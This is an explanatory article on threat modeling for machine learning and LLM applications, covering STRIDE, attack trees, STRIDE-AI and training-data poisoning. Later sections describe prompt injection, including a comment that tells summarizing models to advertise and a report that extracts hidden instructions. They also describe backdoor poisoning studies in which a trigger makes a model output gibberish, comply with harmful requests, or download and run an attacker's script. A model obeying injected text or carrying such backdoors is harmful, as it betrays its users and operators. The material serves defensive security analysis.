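# Threat Modeling for Machine Learning and LLM Applications

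## What threat modeling is and what a language model adds

Threat modeling is working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about that. Engineers usually do it at the design stage, when flaws are easy to fix. The result, called a threat model, is a structured account of the system, the possible problems, and the team's planned responses. The practice developed in software security, much of it at Microsoft from the late 1990s on. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, covers privacy as well as security. Teams now apply the same tools to machine learning systems, where some work unchanged and others fit less well.

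### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling for Microsoft's development process in the 2000s, boiled the practice down to four questions:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, usually with a diagram.
2. "What can go wrong?" The answers are the threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat needs a response.
4. "Did we do a good job?" Here the team reviews its own work.

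The wording of the four questions took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends it almost word by word. Asking what a team is "working on" focuses it on the part it is changing now, while asking what it is "building" tends to reopen every old decision. "What can go wrong?" uses no security vocabulary, so a manager who could not define a threat can still answer it.

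The third question is worded without "fix" because fixing is only one option. A team can mitigate a risk by adding a defense, eliminate it by changing the design, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack's example is a signup process that collects photographs of identity documents. The company would have to protect the photographs for years and would never look at them again, so the sensible answer is to stop collecting them. The risk that remains once all the chosen defenses are in place is called residual risk.

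The fourth question is the hardest. It began as a mechanical check that there was a diagram and that someone had filed the bugs, and grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Manifesto's standard is only a "good enough" job. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft guide for developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admitted that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

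### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The usual answer to the first question is a data-flow diagram, or DFD. Software engineers used DFDs before security engineers did, as Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*. A DFD has four kinds of element. An external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a person or another company's service. A process is running code. A data store is data at rest in a file or database, and a data flow is information moving between the other three.

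Security engineers added the trust boundary, a dotted line where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack's 2008 account of the company's methods, defines it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues say more bluntly that you don't trust what is on the other side, and they call the boundary perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

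For the second question, Microsoft had STRIDE, a list of six classes of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal paper, introduced the list and urged every Microsoft product team to go through it during design. The paper also distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is anything that might happen, maliciously or not, and harm the system. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, and an attack is a malicious intruder's attempt to exploit that vulnerability. If the threat is that a stranger reads a customer's phone number, the vulnerability might be an unencrypted connection, and the attack might be someone in the same café recording the traffic.

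Each STRIDE class is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The first three columns below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the last follows Hernan and colleagues.

| Class | Meaning | Property it violates | Elements it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Authentication | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data flows, data stores |
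| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone with no right to see it | Confidentiality | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities without authorization | Authorization | Processes |

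STRIDE-per-element means checking each element only against the classes in its row. Microsoft had earlier relied on brainstorming, which may work for experts but gives patchy results that another team can't repeat. Two of its engineers, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, then reviewed records of past vulnerabilities and found that threats cluster by type of element. This makes sense because a data flow, for example, has no account to impersonate and no privileges to raise. The one exception to the table is a data store that holds logs, which also needs a check for repudiation because an attacker could delete the logs to destroy evidence.

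The chart reflected the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issued security updates, and Shostack expected other organizations to extend or replace it.

### A web form without AI

Suppose a town council lets residents report potholes through a web form with fields for a street, a description and a phone number. A web application checks each report and writes it to a database, and a clerk later signs in and reads the new reports. On the diagram, the resident and the clerk are external entities, the web application is a process and the database is a data store. The four data flows run from the resident to the application, from the application to the database, from the database back to the application, and from the application to the clerk.

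The drawing includes the clerk because of a rule of thumb from Hernan and colleagues that if data goes into a store and nobody reads it, the drawing is probably missing something. The trust boundary runs around the application and the database. Both people are outside it because anyone on the internet can send the application anything, with or without the form, and the person typing the clerk's password may not be the clerk.

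Six classes against eight elements would make 48 checks. STRIDE-per-element cuts that to 25, and these are some of the threats that turn up:

- Resident and clerk (spoofing, repudiation): a prankster files reports under a neighbor's phone number, or guesses the clerk's password. After an accident, the clerk denies ever having opened the report about that hole.
- The two flows that cross the boundary (tampering, information disclosure, denial of service): on an unencrypted connection, someone on the same network reads the phone number or changes the street. A flood of junk traffic keeps real reports out.
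- Web application (all six): a copycat site poses as the council's. An intruder alters the code. The application keeps no record of who did what. An error message gives away details of the database. An oversized entry crashes the program. A resident types a database command into the description field, and the application runs it.
- Database (tampering, information disclosure, denial of service): an employee with legitimate access edits reports or copies the phone numbers, or junk entries fill the disk.
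- The two flows inside the boundary (the same three classes): these deserve less effort, but they do not drop off the list. If the council later moves the database to another machine, the assumption that protected them is gone.

The best-known case is the database command, where the attack is called SQL injection after the language of the commands. The application pastes the resident's text into a command, and the database cannot distinguish that text from the programmer's words. The attack could be classed equally well as tampering or elevation of privilege, and Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying about such choices. The standard fix is to have the application send the command and the resident's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

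The rest of the third question is mostly routine. The council can encrypt the connections and ask the clerk for a second proof of identity. It might decide to accept prank reports, because an inspector looks at every hole before a crew goes out.

None of this proves that the design is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that parts that each resist spoofing may still be vulnerable to it when combined, and researchers have since measured what STRIDE analyses miss. The guide's own worked example, a system that collects sales figures, includes a small miss. The element-by-element analysis overlooks a very simple attack, in which a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii submits the same valid figures twice. Hernan and colleagues found it with a ready-made tree of questions about ways to tamper with a data flow. The pothole form has the same weakness, since a resident could submit one report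 fifty times to make it look urgent.

### Attack trees

STRIDE starts from the parts of a system. An attack tree starts from what the attacker wants. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it underneath, joined by OR where any one of them is enough and by AND where the attacker needs them all. His example is a safe. Two pieces of that tree, of three nodes each, show both kinds of join:

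```
Learn the combination (OR)
├── Find it written down
└── Get it from the owner

Eavesdrop on the owner (AND)
├── Listen to the conversation
└── Get the owner to say the combination
```

The second piece fits into the first because eavesdropping is one way to get the combination from the owner. Larger trees combine pieces the same way, and a finished tree for one component can become a branch of a larger tree.

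The analyst can then put values on the leaves and work upward. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any child is, and an AND node only when every child is. If they are costs to the attacker, the rules are:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

With Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raised that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would hire thugs to make threats instead. A list of threats would not show this change in the attacker's choice. Attack-defense trees, a later variant, add the defenses to the tree.

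*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), which compares threat modeling methods and proposes a new one, describes attack trees as a tool for depth: they help once the analyst has identified the goal at the root of the tree, but do little to reveal a goal that nobody has thought of. In practice, a team can use STRIDE to find goals and then build attack trees for the worst of them.

### The parts that AI adds

These methods were developed for deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, generative systems and agents break many of those assumptions. The diagrams need less change. In *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats from language models, Shostack (2026) draws a product built around a downloaded model with ordinary data flow diagram symbols and finds no need for new ones.

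Suppose the council adds a language model that summarizes each pothole report and assigns it to a repair crew. The model learned from training data, a huge data store that someone else assembled and the council has never seen. Planting or altering documents there to make the trained model misbehave is called data poisoning. Training produced the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. They are stored in a file that an attacker can copy or replace. The council is a caller, meaning a team that builds on a model someone else trained and cannot change its training.

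When a report comes in, the application assembles the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers. It contains the council's instructions followed by the resident's description. A retrieval system may search past reports from the same street and add passages from them. If the council connects the model to tools, such as a function that sends out a work order, the model becomes an agent, which can act as well as answer.

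Most parts of an LLM application are easy to place on a data flow diagram. Training data and weights are data stores, and the running model and each tool are processes. The context window is harder to place because it exists inside a process and mixes text from both sides of the trust boundary. People disagree about whether a further boundary can be drawn inside it.

That mixture allows prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Shostack's company has a harmless example on its website, a comment asking any language model that summarizes the page to mention that his trainings are amazing. A model that complies gives its user an advertisement instead of a plain summary. The application has put its own request and the page's text into one context window, and current models do not enforce a security boundary there, as David C writes for the UK's National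 Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in a document, an email or, as here, a web page.

Prompt injection closely resembles the database command in the pothole form. Kohnfelder and Garg had already listed running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process under elevation of privilege, and prompt injection is much the same failure with English in place of code. The council's programmers can protect the database by sending it the command and the resident's text separately, but they can't do the same for the model, which receives everything as one sequence. Shostack calls the problem currently unsolvable.

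Teams looking for such threats can start from published lists. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogs attacks on AI systems under sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Its labels separate techniques seen in real attacks from those that researchers have demonstrated or think feasible. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from the security nonprofit OWASP (2026), ranks the ten risks that its contributors consider most critical for products built on language models.

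Some of the ten risks that SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists in order are STRIDE classes under newer names. Data and model poisoning is tampering, and unbounded consumption is largely denial of service. Misinformation, in seventh place, fits none of the six classes well, because a model can give a confident false answer without any attacker. STRIDE had gaps of this sort before language models. A University of Wisconsin textbook chapter, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), points out that STRIDE has no class for a medical device whose faulty configuration injures a patient.

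Prompt injection is first on the OWASP list for the third time, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that it would not make the top ten by raw count of incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if practitioners were overrating the threat. The ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often these attacks succeed.

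## STRIDE applied to the assets of a machine learning pipeline

Catalogs such as ATLAS describe attacks in general, so a team still has to work out which of its own data sets and models each attack could reach. Mauri and Damiani proposed a procedure for this in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Later papers on threat modeling for machine learning often cite this procedure, sometimes only to contrast it with their own approach. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) is an unrelated framework with the same name.

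In STRIDE-AI, the analyst goes through assets, such as a training set or a finished model, instead of the boxes and arrows of a data-flow diagram, as in STRIDE-per-element. For each asset, the analyst works out how it could fail, names the security property that the failure would violate, and identifies the matching STRIDE class. The last step is to choose controls.

### The assets at each stage

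Mauri and Damiani follow a model from its requirements to its maintenance and note what each stage uses or produces. These are the data and model assets:

| Stage | Assets |
|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Requirements |
| Data management | Raw data, pre-processed data, the algorithms that clean the data |
| Model learning | Labeled data, validation data, learning algorithm, model parameters (the weights), trained model |
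| Model tuning | Hyper-parameters (settings that control the training), augmented data (extra examples made by altering real ones) |
| Deployment | Deployed model, inferences (the model's outputs) |
| Maintenance | Held-out test cases, kept back to check the model in use |

The scheme has six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as hardware designs and database schemas). Only data, models and artefacts have tables of failures, which cover 18 assets in total. The scheme also lists data labellers and the software libraries used to train the model as assets, but analysts have to work out for themselves how these could fail.

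Labeled data is a good asset for showing how STRIDE works. Each example comes with the right answer attached, such as a day's readings from a solar plant marked "failed the next morning" or "did not fail". The model learns to predict the labels from the readings, so whoever controls the labels has a good deal of control over the model.

### How each asset can fail

For the second step, Mauri and Damiani borrow failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace, nuclear and car engineering. A failure mode is a way something can fail, and an effect is the harm that follows.

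The people responsible for an asset first write down what it is supposed to do and what it must not do. They or their colleagues note which other assets it depends on and list defects that could stop it from doing its job, with causes or effects for each. A security analyst then maps the listed failures to threats. The 2022 paper supplies questions to help, including what has gone wrong with the asset before and how someone could misuse it.

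Labeled data is used to train the model. It fails at this purpose if enough examples are missing, if someone adds enough spurious ones, or if enough labels are flipped. The method does not define these thresholds, which have to be determined through poisoning experiments.

Engineers use validation data to check the model during training, and often stop when the error on it starts to rise, because that suggests the model is memorizing its training examples. Mauri and Damiani point out that altering a single validation item may cause a false rise and end training early. Training and validation data could therefore need quite different protection, even if they look the same and are stored in the same database.

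Many of the failures can happen without an attacker. Raw data may cover only the easiest cases. If a team cleans its data before splitting off the test set, information about the test examples can leak into training and make the model look better than it is. An attacker can also cause some of these failures. The papers cite reports of companies that published biased data, hoping competitors would train on it.

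### New definitions for the six properties

The third step connects each failure to one of the six properties STRIDE protects. Mauri and Damiani keep the usual descriptions of the six threat classes but redefine the properties for machine learning, which changes what each class covers.

| Property and class | Ordinary threat | Property redefined for machine learning | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
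| Authenticity (spoofing) | A user takes on another's identity | The model verifiably generated the output | The concern moves from who a user is to where an output came from |
| Integrity (tampering) | An attacker modifies data | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information anywhere in the model's life cycle | Very little, except that it explicitly covers training |
| Non-repudiation (repudiation) | A user deletes a record in order to deny an action | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output | It concerns the model's outputs instead of a user's actions |
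| Confidentiality (information disclosure) | An attacker steals sensitive information | Using the model exposes nothing but its input and output | Leaks through normal use now count |
| Availability (denial of service) | An attacker exhausts the system's resources | Given inputs, the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise | A model that runs perfectly and answers uselessly now counts as unavailable |
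| Authorization (elevation of privilege) | A user gains an administrator's powers | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | It narrows to permission to use the model |

The definition of availability changes the most. A server that answers every request in a tenth of a second is available under the ordinary definition, but not under the new one if someone has poisoned the model so badly that its answers are useless.

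Confidentiality also gets a more exact definition for training sets. Call the labeled training set *f* and the model trained on it *F*. Now remove one entry *e*, put a random entry *r* in its place, and train a second model *F′* on the result:

*f′* = *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

The training set is confidential if someone who observes the model's behavior can infer no more about any training example than if the model had been trained without it. This is close to differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one record can affect what a system reveals. A nearest-neighbor model fails this test completely. It answers each query with the label of the most similar training example, so it has to contain the training set, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

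Once the properties are defined, the fourth step is mostly looking things up. The 2022 tables list the properties each asset needs, and those properties determine its threats. For example, labeled data needs authenticity and integrity, so its threats are spoofing and tampering.

That row is missing availability and confidentiality. Beside it, Mauri and Damiani describe a known attack on availability that adds random samples until no model trained on the data can produce a meaningful answer. They also used a labeled training set as their example when they defined confidentiality. An analyst who copied only the row would miss threats to both properties.

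### The TOREADOR case

The worked example comes from TOREADOR, an EU-funded project with a platform for training and running models. One of its partners, the renewable energy company Light-source, wanted to predict equipment failures at solar plants before they caused power cuts.

Sensors at each plant send readings such as voltage, current and power to a data logger, a small networked card that signs them. The logger forwards them to Light-source's computers, where a program removes identifying details. If the data is for training, Light-source also adds the labels. It then streams the data to the TOREADOR platform, which stores it and uses it to train the model or to predict failures. The predictions go back to Light-source, where employees read them on a dashboard and decide what to repair.

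The 2021 paper identifies nine assets in this system. Each cross marks a threat, with the columns in STRIDE order:

| Asset | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess raw data | × | × | | | | |
| Raw data (stream) | × | × | | | | |
| Raw data (batch) | × | × | | | | × |
| Training data (stream) | × | × | | | | |
| Training and validation data (stream) | × | × | × | | | × |
| Input data (stream) | × | × | × | | | |
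| Model parameters and hyper-parameters | | × | × | | | |
| Inferences (stream) | × | × | × | | × | |
| Inferences (batch) | × | × | | | × | × |

The analysis lists tampering as a threat to every asset but information disclosure as a threat to none, which is odd for a system that includes a program to remove identifying details. *STRIDE AI*, a set of course slides on the same method and case, does include a disclosure threat, in which an eavesdropper on the connection from the sensors steals the training data. The slides recommend encrypting the connection.

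For the labeled training data, in the fourth row, spoofing means that an attacker poses as Light-source to the TOREADOR platform, or as the platform to Light-source. Mauri and Damiani call this a standard failure of distributed systems. It is spoofing in the traditional sense rather than under their new definition, which concerns where a model's output came from.

For tampering, they draw a small attack tree:

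```
Tamper with the training data (OR)
├── Inject items that did not come from Light-source
└── Flip the labels on genuine items
```

The data loggers sign their readings, so injected items would lack a valid signature, and the analyst can delete the first branch. The second branch stays because Light-source adds the labels after the loggers have signed, so the signature doesn't cover them. An attacker could mark the failing equipment as healthy without changing any readings, and the data sent to the platform would still pass the signature check. This is the most useful finding in the case, and a review that checked only whether the data was signed could easily miss it.

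The 2022 paper also lists two threats to the trained model, tampering and denial of service. In its example of tampering, someone with remote access to the platform switches the model from a GPU to a CPU. The model then takes twice as long and its predictions arrive out of date, which many analysts would call denial of service.

Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores.

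| Threat | Average score |
|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risk. Mauri and Damiani concede that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and they use the method only for a quick first assessment. The gap between the first two averages equals a two-point difference in one of the five scores, so another analyst could easily reverse the order.

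### The missing last step

The case does not extend to choosing controls. The signatures and the TOREADOR platform's two-factor login, which makes stolen passwords less useful, were already part of the design, and the case adds no control against label flipping. In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani promise support for selecting controls, but in the conclusion they place selection outside the paper's scope and note that no framework of controls designed for machine learning was available. They suggest distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, as a possible basis for one.

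More simply, Light-source could sign each example again after it is labeled. That would protect the labels on their way to the platform, but not from an attacker already inside the labeling system. The slides describe a control as pruning the tree, and this one would prune only part of the branch. Light-source would have to accept the residual risk or monitor the labeling system more closely.

### Starting from assets or from components

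Jaal and Bahsi's *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025) uses the more usual method, STRIDE-per-element, on a data-flow diagram of a system that monitors patients at home. It covers the system's machine learning parts, which are four processes, a data store and nine data flows. It identifies 18 threats, ten of them conventional and eight specific to machine learning.

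In Jaal and Bahsi's diagram, labeled data is an arrow from the process that prepares it to the process that trains the model. Because it is an arrow, the analyst has to consider whether someone could read the data as well as alter it. Jaal and Bahsi therefore list eavesdropping on the training data, which is missing from the TOREADOR table.

However, that single arrow carries all the labeled data into training, so the diagram doesn't show the validation examples separately. Nothing on it would prompt an analyst to notice that one bad validation example can do damage that one bad training example usually can't. A flawed requirement is even harder to find this way, because it isn't a process, a store or a flow. Jaal and Bahsi also leave out the flow of the trained model from training to tuning, since both processes lie inside one trust boundary. STRIDE-AI lists the trained model as an asset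 wherever it is in the pipeline.

The asset list better shows how the same kind of data can fail in different roles, while the diagram better shows where an attacker could get at it. Identifying the label-flipping threat required both, because an analyst had to know that flipped labels ruin a training set and, from the data flow, that signing happens before labeling. Jaal and Bahsi complain that STRIDE-AI's diagram uses non-standard notation and that its connection to the threats is unclear. They also consider FMEA complicated for security staff who have never worked in safety engineering.

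### How much the analyst has to decide

The mapping is less mechanical than the tables make it look. The general table assigns raw data four properties, but not integrity. The TOREADOR case assigns integrity to all three kinds of raw data, and assigns confidentiality and availability to none of them. That may be right for a solar plant, but Mauri and Damiani don't explain it, so a newcomer would not know when to depart from the general table.

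*sAIfe* (Messas, 2024), a master's thesis at the State University of Londrina in Brazil, is the one detailed account of an outsider using the method. Messas applied it to the model in a web application called ConsistencIA. The table for deployed models lists all six properties, so all six threats applied and the lookup ruled none out. STRIDE-per-element would have given the same six for any process. Messas found the next step the hardest, because working out how each threat could happen took original thought, with one generic example per threat for guidance.

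The results show that the definitions guide the analyst only loosely. Spoofing and elevation of privilege were nearly the same scenario, in which an attacker poses as an authorized user to get predictions. For repudiation, Messas described an attacker who deletes records so that the system can't explain a prediction, which differs from denying that the model produced it. The exercise also produced no mitigations, while Messas's own method produced eight for the same model. Messas was promoting a rival method and tried STRIDE-AI on only one component, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, the complaint about mitigations matches what Mauri and Damiani themselves say about controls.

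The remaining evidence for the method is the TOREADOR case, which Mauri and Damiani chose and analyzed themselves. They did not compare the results with ordinary STRIDE or have a second team repeat the analysis, so nobody knows how many threats they missed. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues make the same criticism in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which introduces ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of the mapping. The case does show that someone who knows the method and the system well can use the method to find a real gap. Mauri and Damiani themselves say that nobody could list every failure at the first attempt, and that teams should keep updating the list.

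### What came after

The extended paper appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and its examples are models that classify things or predict numbers. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) classed STRIDE-AI as a method for machine learning in general and chose three others to try on a company's generative AI system.

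The asset list omits prompts, the context window, the retrieval system and tools, but a team could easily add rows for them. Many of the existing rows pose a different problem for a caller such as the town council, because they cover assets it can't reach, such as labeled data and hyper-parameters.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into STRIDE, because it can succeed without clearly violating any of the six properties as Mauri and Damiani define them. Suppose a resident writes a pothole report that persuades the council's model to order an unnecessary repair. The resident was allowed to submit text, so authorization holds. The model produced the output and nobody can deny it, so authenticity and non-repudiation hold. The output is coherent, so availability holds. If the report instead makes the model repeat its hidden instructions, confidentiality still holds, because the instructions were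 part of the model's input and the definition allows the model to expose its input. An analyst could stretch integrity to cover the attack by arguing that the resident had permission to add a description but not a command, although the definition concerns who may add information, not what the model does with it.

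## Threat modeling training data and downloaded models

The solar company in the TOREADOR case knew which devices its readings came from, because the data loggers signed them. A company that trains a language model on web text has no such assurance, because strangers wrote most of the text and some of them can still edit it. A caller such as the town council may download the finished weights without even learning what text went into them.

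### From a web page to a caller's computer

This diagram follows text from the public web to a copy of the weights on a caller's computer. The dashed lines are trust boundaries.

```
Public web pages
    │
- - │ - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -
    ▼
Collection ──► Filtering ──► Pretraining ──► Fine-tuning ──► Weights

▲             │
- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - │ - - - - - - │ -

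│             ▼

Labeling     Publication

│
- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - │ -

▼

Download
```

Pretraining needs no labels, because the model learns to predict the next word. People add labels during fine-tuning, when they write or rate sample answers. Publishing a model usually means uploading its weights to a model hub, a website where people share them.

| Step | Who can write to it | What the usual checks cover |
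|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the crawler visits | Blocked sites, but not who wrote a passage |
| Filtering | The trainer's engineers | Language, length, repetition, general quality |
| Labeling | Contractors, sometimes users | Samples of the labelers' work |
| Pretraining | The trainer's staff | The model's error and benchmark scores |
| Fine-tuning | The trainer's staff | Helpfulness and safety on test prompts |
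| Publication | Anyone with an account on the hub | Known malware, on some hubs |
| Download | The hub, or anyone who breaks into it | A checksum or signature, if the caller compares it |

Developers of outside software belong in several of these rows. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that such software may run inside the training environment, where a malicious component could alter the data.

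Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment would survive collection and filtering. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many trainers start from, and replaced real comments with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. They multiplied three probabilities:

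P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750. The filters remove pages with their original comments almost as often as the same pages with planted comments. With the original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the planted ones. The filters score whole documents, and a short comment barely changes a document's score.

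Graf and colleagues also ruled out ads as a way to get text into Common Crawl. Advertisers can put text on other people's pages, but most ads load after the page does, so Common Crawl's copy doesn't include them.

### Microsoft's 2019 guidance

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's reviewers to move the trust boundary by assuming that attackers have compromised both the training data and its supplier. The threat model therefore includes the data stores and the machines that host them. Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because teams depended on uncurated public data and had no standard way to detect tampering.

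Much of the guidance consists of questions for a design review. Who can contribute to the training data? How would the team know if someone poisoned it? Could the team find when a bad entry arrived, quarantine it and retrain? Reviewers should also ask how they would attack their own data sources to harm a competitor.

The guidance then describes eleven threats. It rates targeted data poisoning as critical and indiscriminate data poisoning as important. In a targeted attack, someone might submit an antivirus program as malware so that a classifier learns to block it. In the indiscriminate example, an intruder uses SQL injection to break into a website that a company trusts for oil futures data, and can then ruin the company's model without accessing the company's systems.

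The advice on detection is more dated. Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the data's distribution daily and removing outliers. This suits a malware classifier that retrains on a steady stream of submissions, but a few hundred bad documents would hardly change those measurements in a web-sized corpus. Microsoft still refers teams to the guidance when their generative AI applications handle sensitive data.

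### The Berryville risk lists

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small research group that analyzes designs rather than individual attacks. Its first analysis, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), divides a generic system into nine components. Three concern data: the raw data, its preparation, and the finished training, validation and test sets. Two concern learning: the algorithm that trains the model and the tests of how well it learned. The other four are the trained model, the inputs users give it, the algorithm that computes its outputs, and the outputs themselves.

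"An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems" lists 78 risks, of which 28 belong to the three data components and ten to the system as a whole. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, rank first, and data poisoning ranks second. Manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use ranks third, followed by attacks through a compromised base model that other teams fine-tune. Some lower-ranked risks, such as results that nobody can reproduce, don't require an attacker.

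BIML adapted the analysis to language models in 2024 and identified 81 risks. In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, Gary McGraw named recursive pollution as the most important. This happens when false text generated by models ends up on the web and later models train on it. Data debt comes next, meaning that trainers inherit errors because their data sets are too big to check. Deliberate data poisoning is a separate entry in the top ten.

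The 2024 analysis also places 23 of the risks inside the foundation model, which a caller can't inspect. McGraw wants regulators to require something like a food ingredients label for these models.

The lists are long, which makes them awkward to use as checklists. On his blog, Shostack + Friends, Shostack puzzled over how the 2020 entry for data confidentiality differed from the one for data storage. The entry on poisoning has a more consequential problem. Its advice to engineers is to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control.

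### 250 documents

Researchers had also described poisoning attacks by the fraction of training data the attacker controls. A typical experiment set this fraction at 0.1%, which means more documents as data sets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random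 tokens.

The poison was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its prompt and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

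The last column below applies the older 0.1% assumption to documents of the same average length, 1,680 tokens.

| Model | Training text | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

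### What a fixed number changes

If the number of documents needed to poison a model is roughly fixed, extra clean text gives little protection, and a larger crawl gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents, which one person could write. It would then be a mistake to base a threat model on the percentage of poisoned data, because that implies that a bigger data set is a defense and that only a well-resourced attacker could poison a large model.

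A filter can also catch a high percentage of planted documents and still miss too many. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 get through. Reviewers should therefore ask how many documents one outsider could get past the filters, rather than what share of the data that outsider controls.

The estimate from Graf and colleagues suggests that an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 comments in the final data. If the attacker targeted only pages with comment sections, the same estimate implies about 6,300 comments, which a spam program could easily post.

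That figure is probably too low for this attack. Some of the sites would block automated posts, and a 37-word comment is far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

### From gibberish to commands

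Souly and colleagues tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they mixed the poisoned data into the training data without filtering it. They stopped before the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Gibberish output is a fairly mild harm, a denial of service that users would notice at once.

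Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful attack. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each one on only clean data to be an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

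The backdoor survived at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the victim's machine. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with such a path, and for 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked far better than sample conversations that showed an agent obeying it. With the file-path trigger, the conversations reached only 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder for filters to spot.

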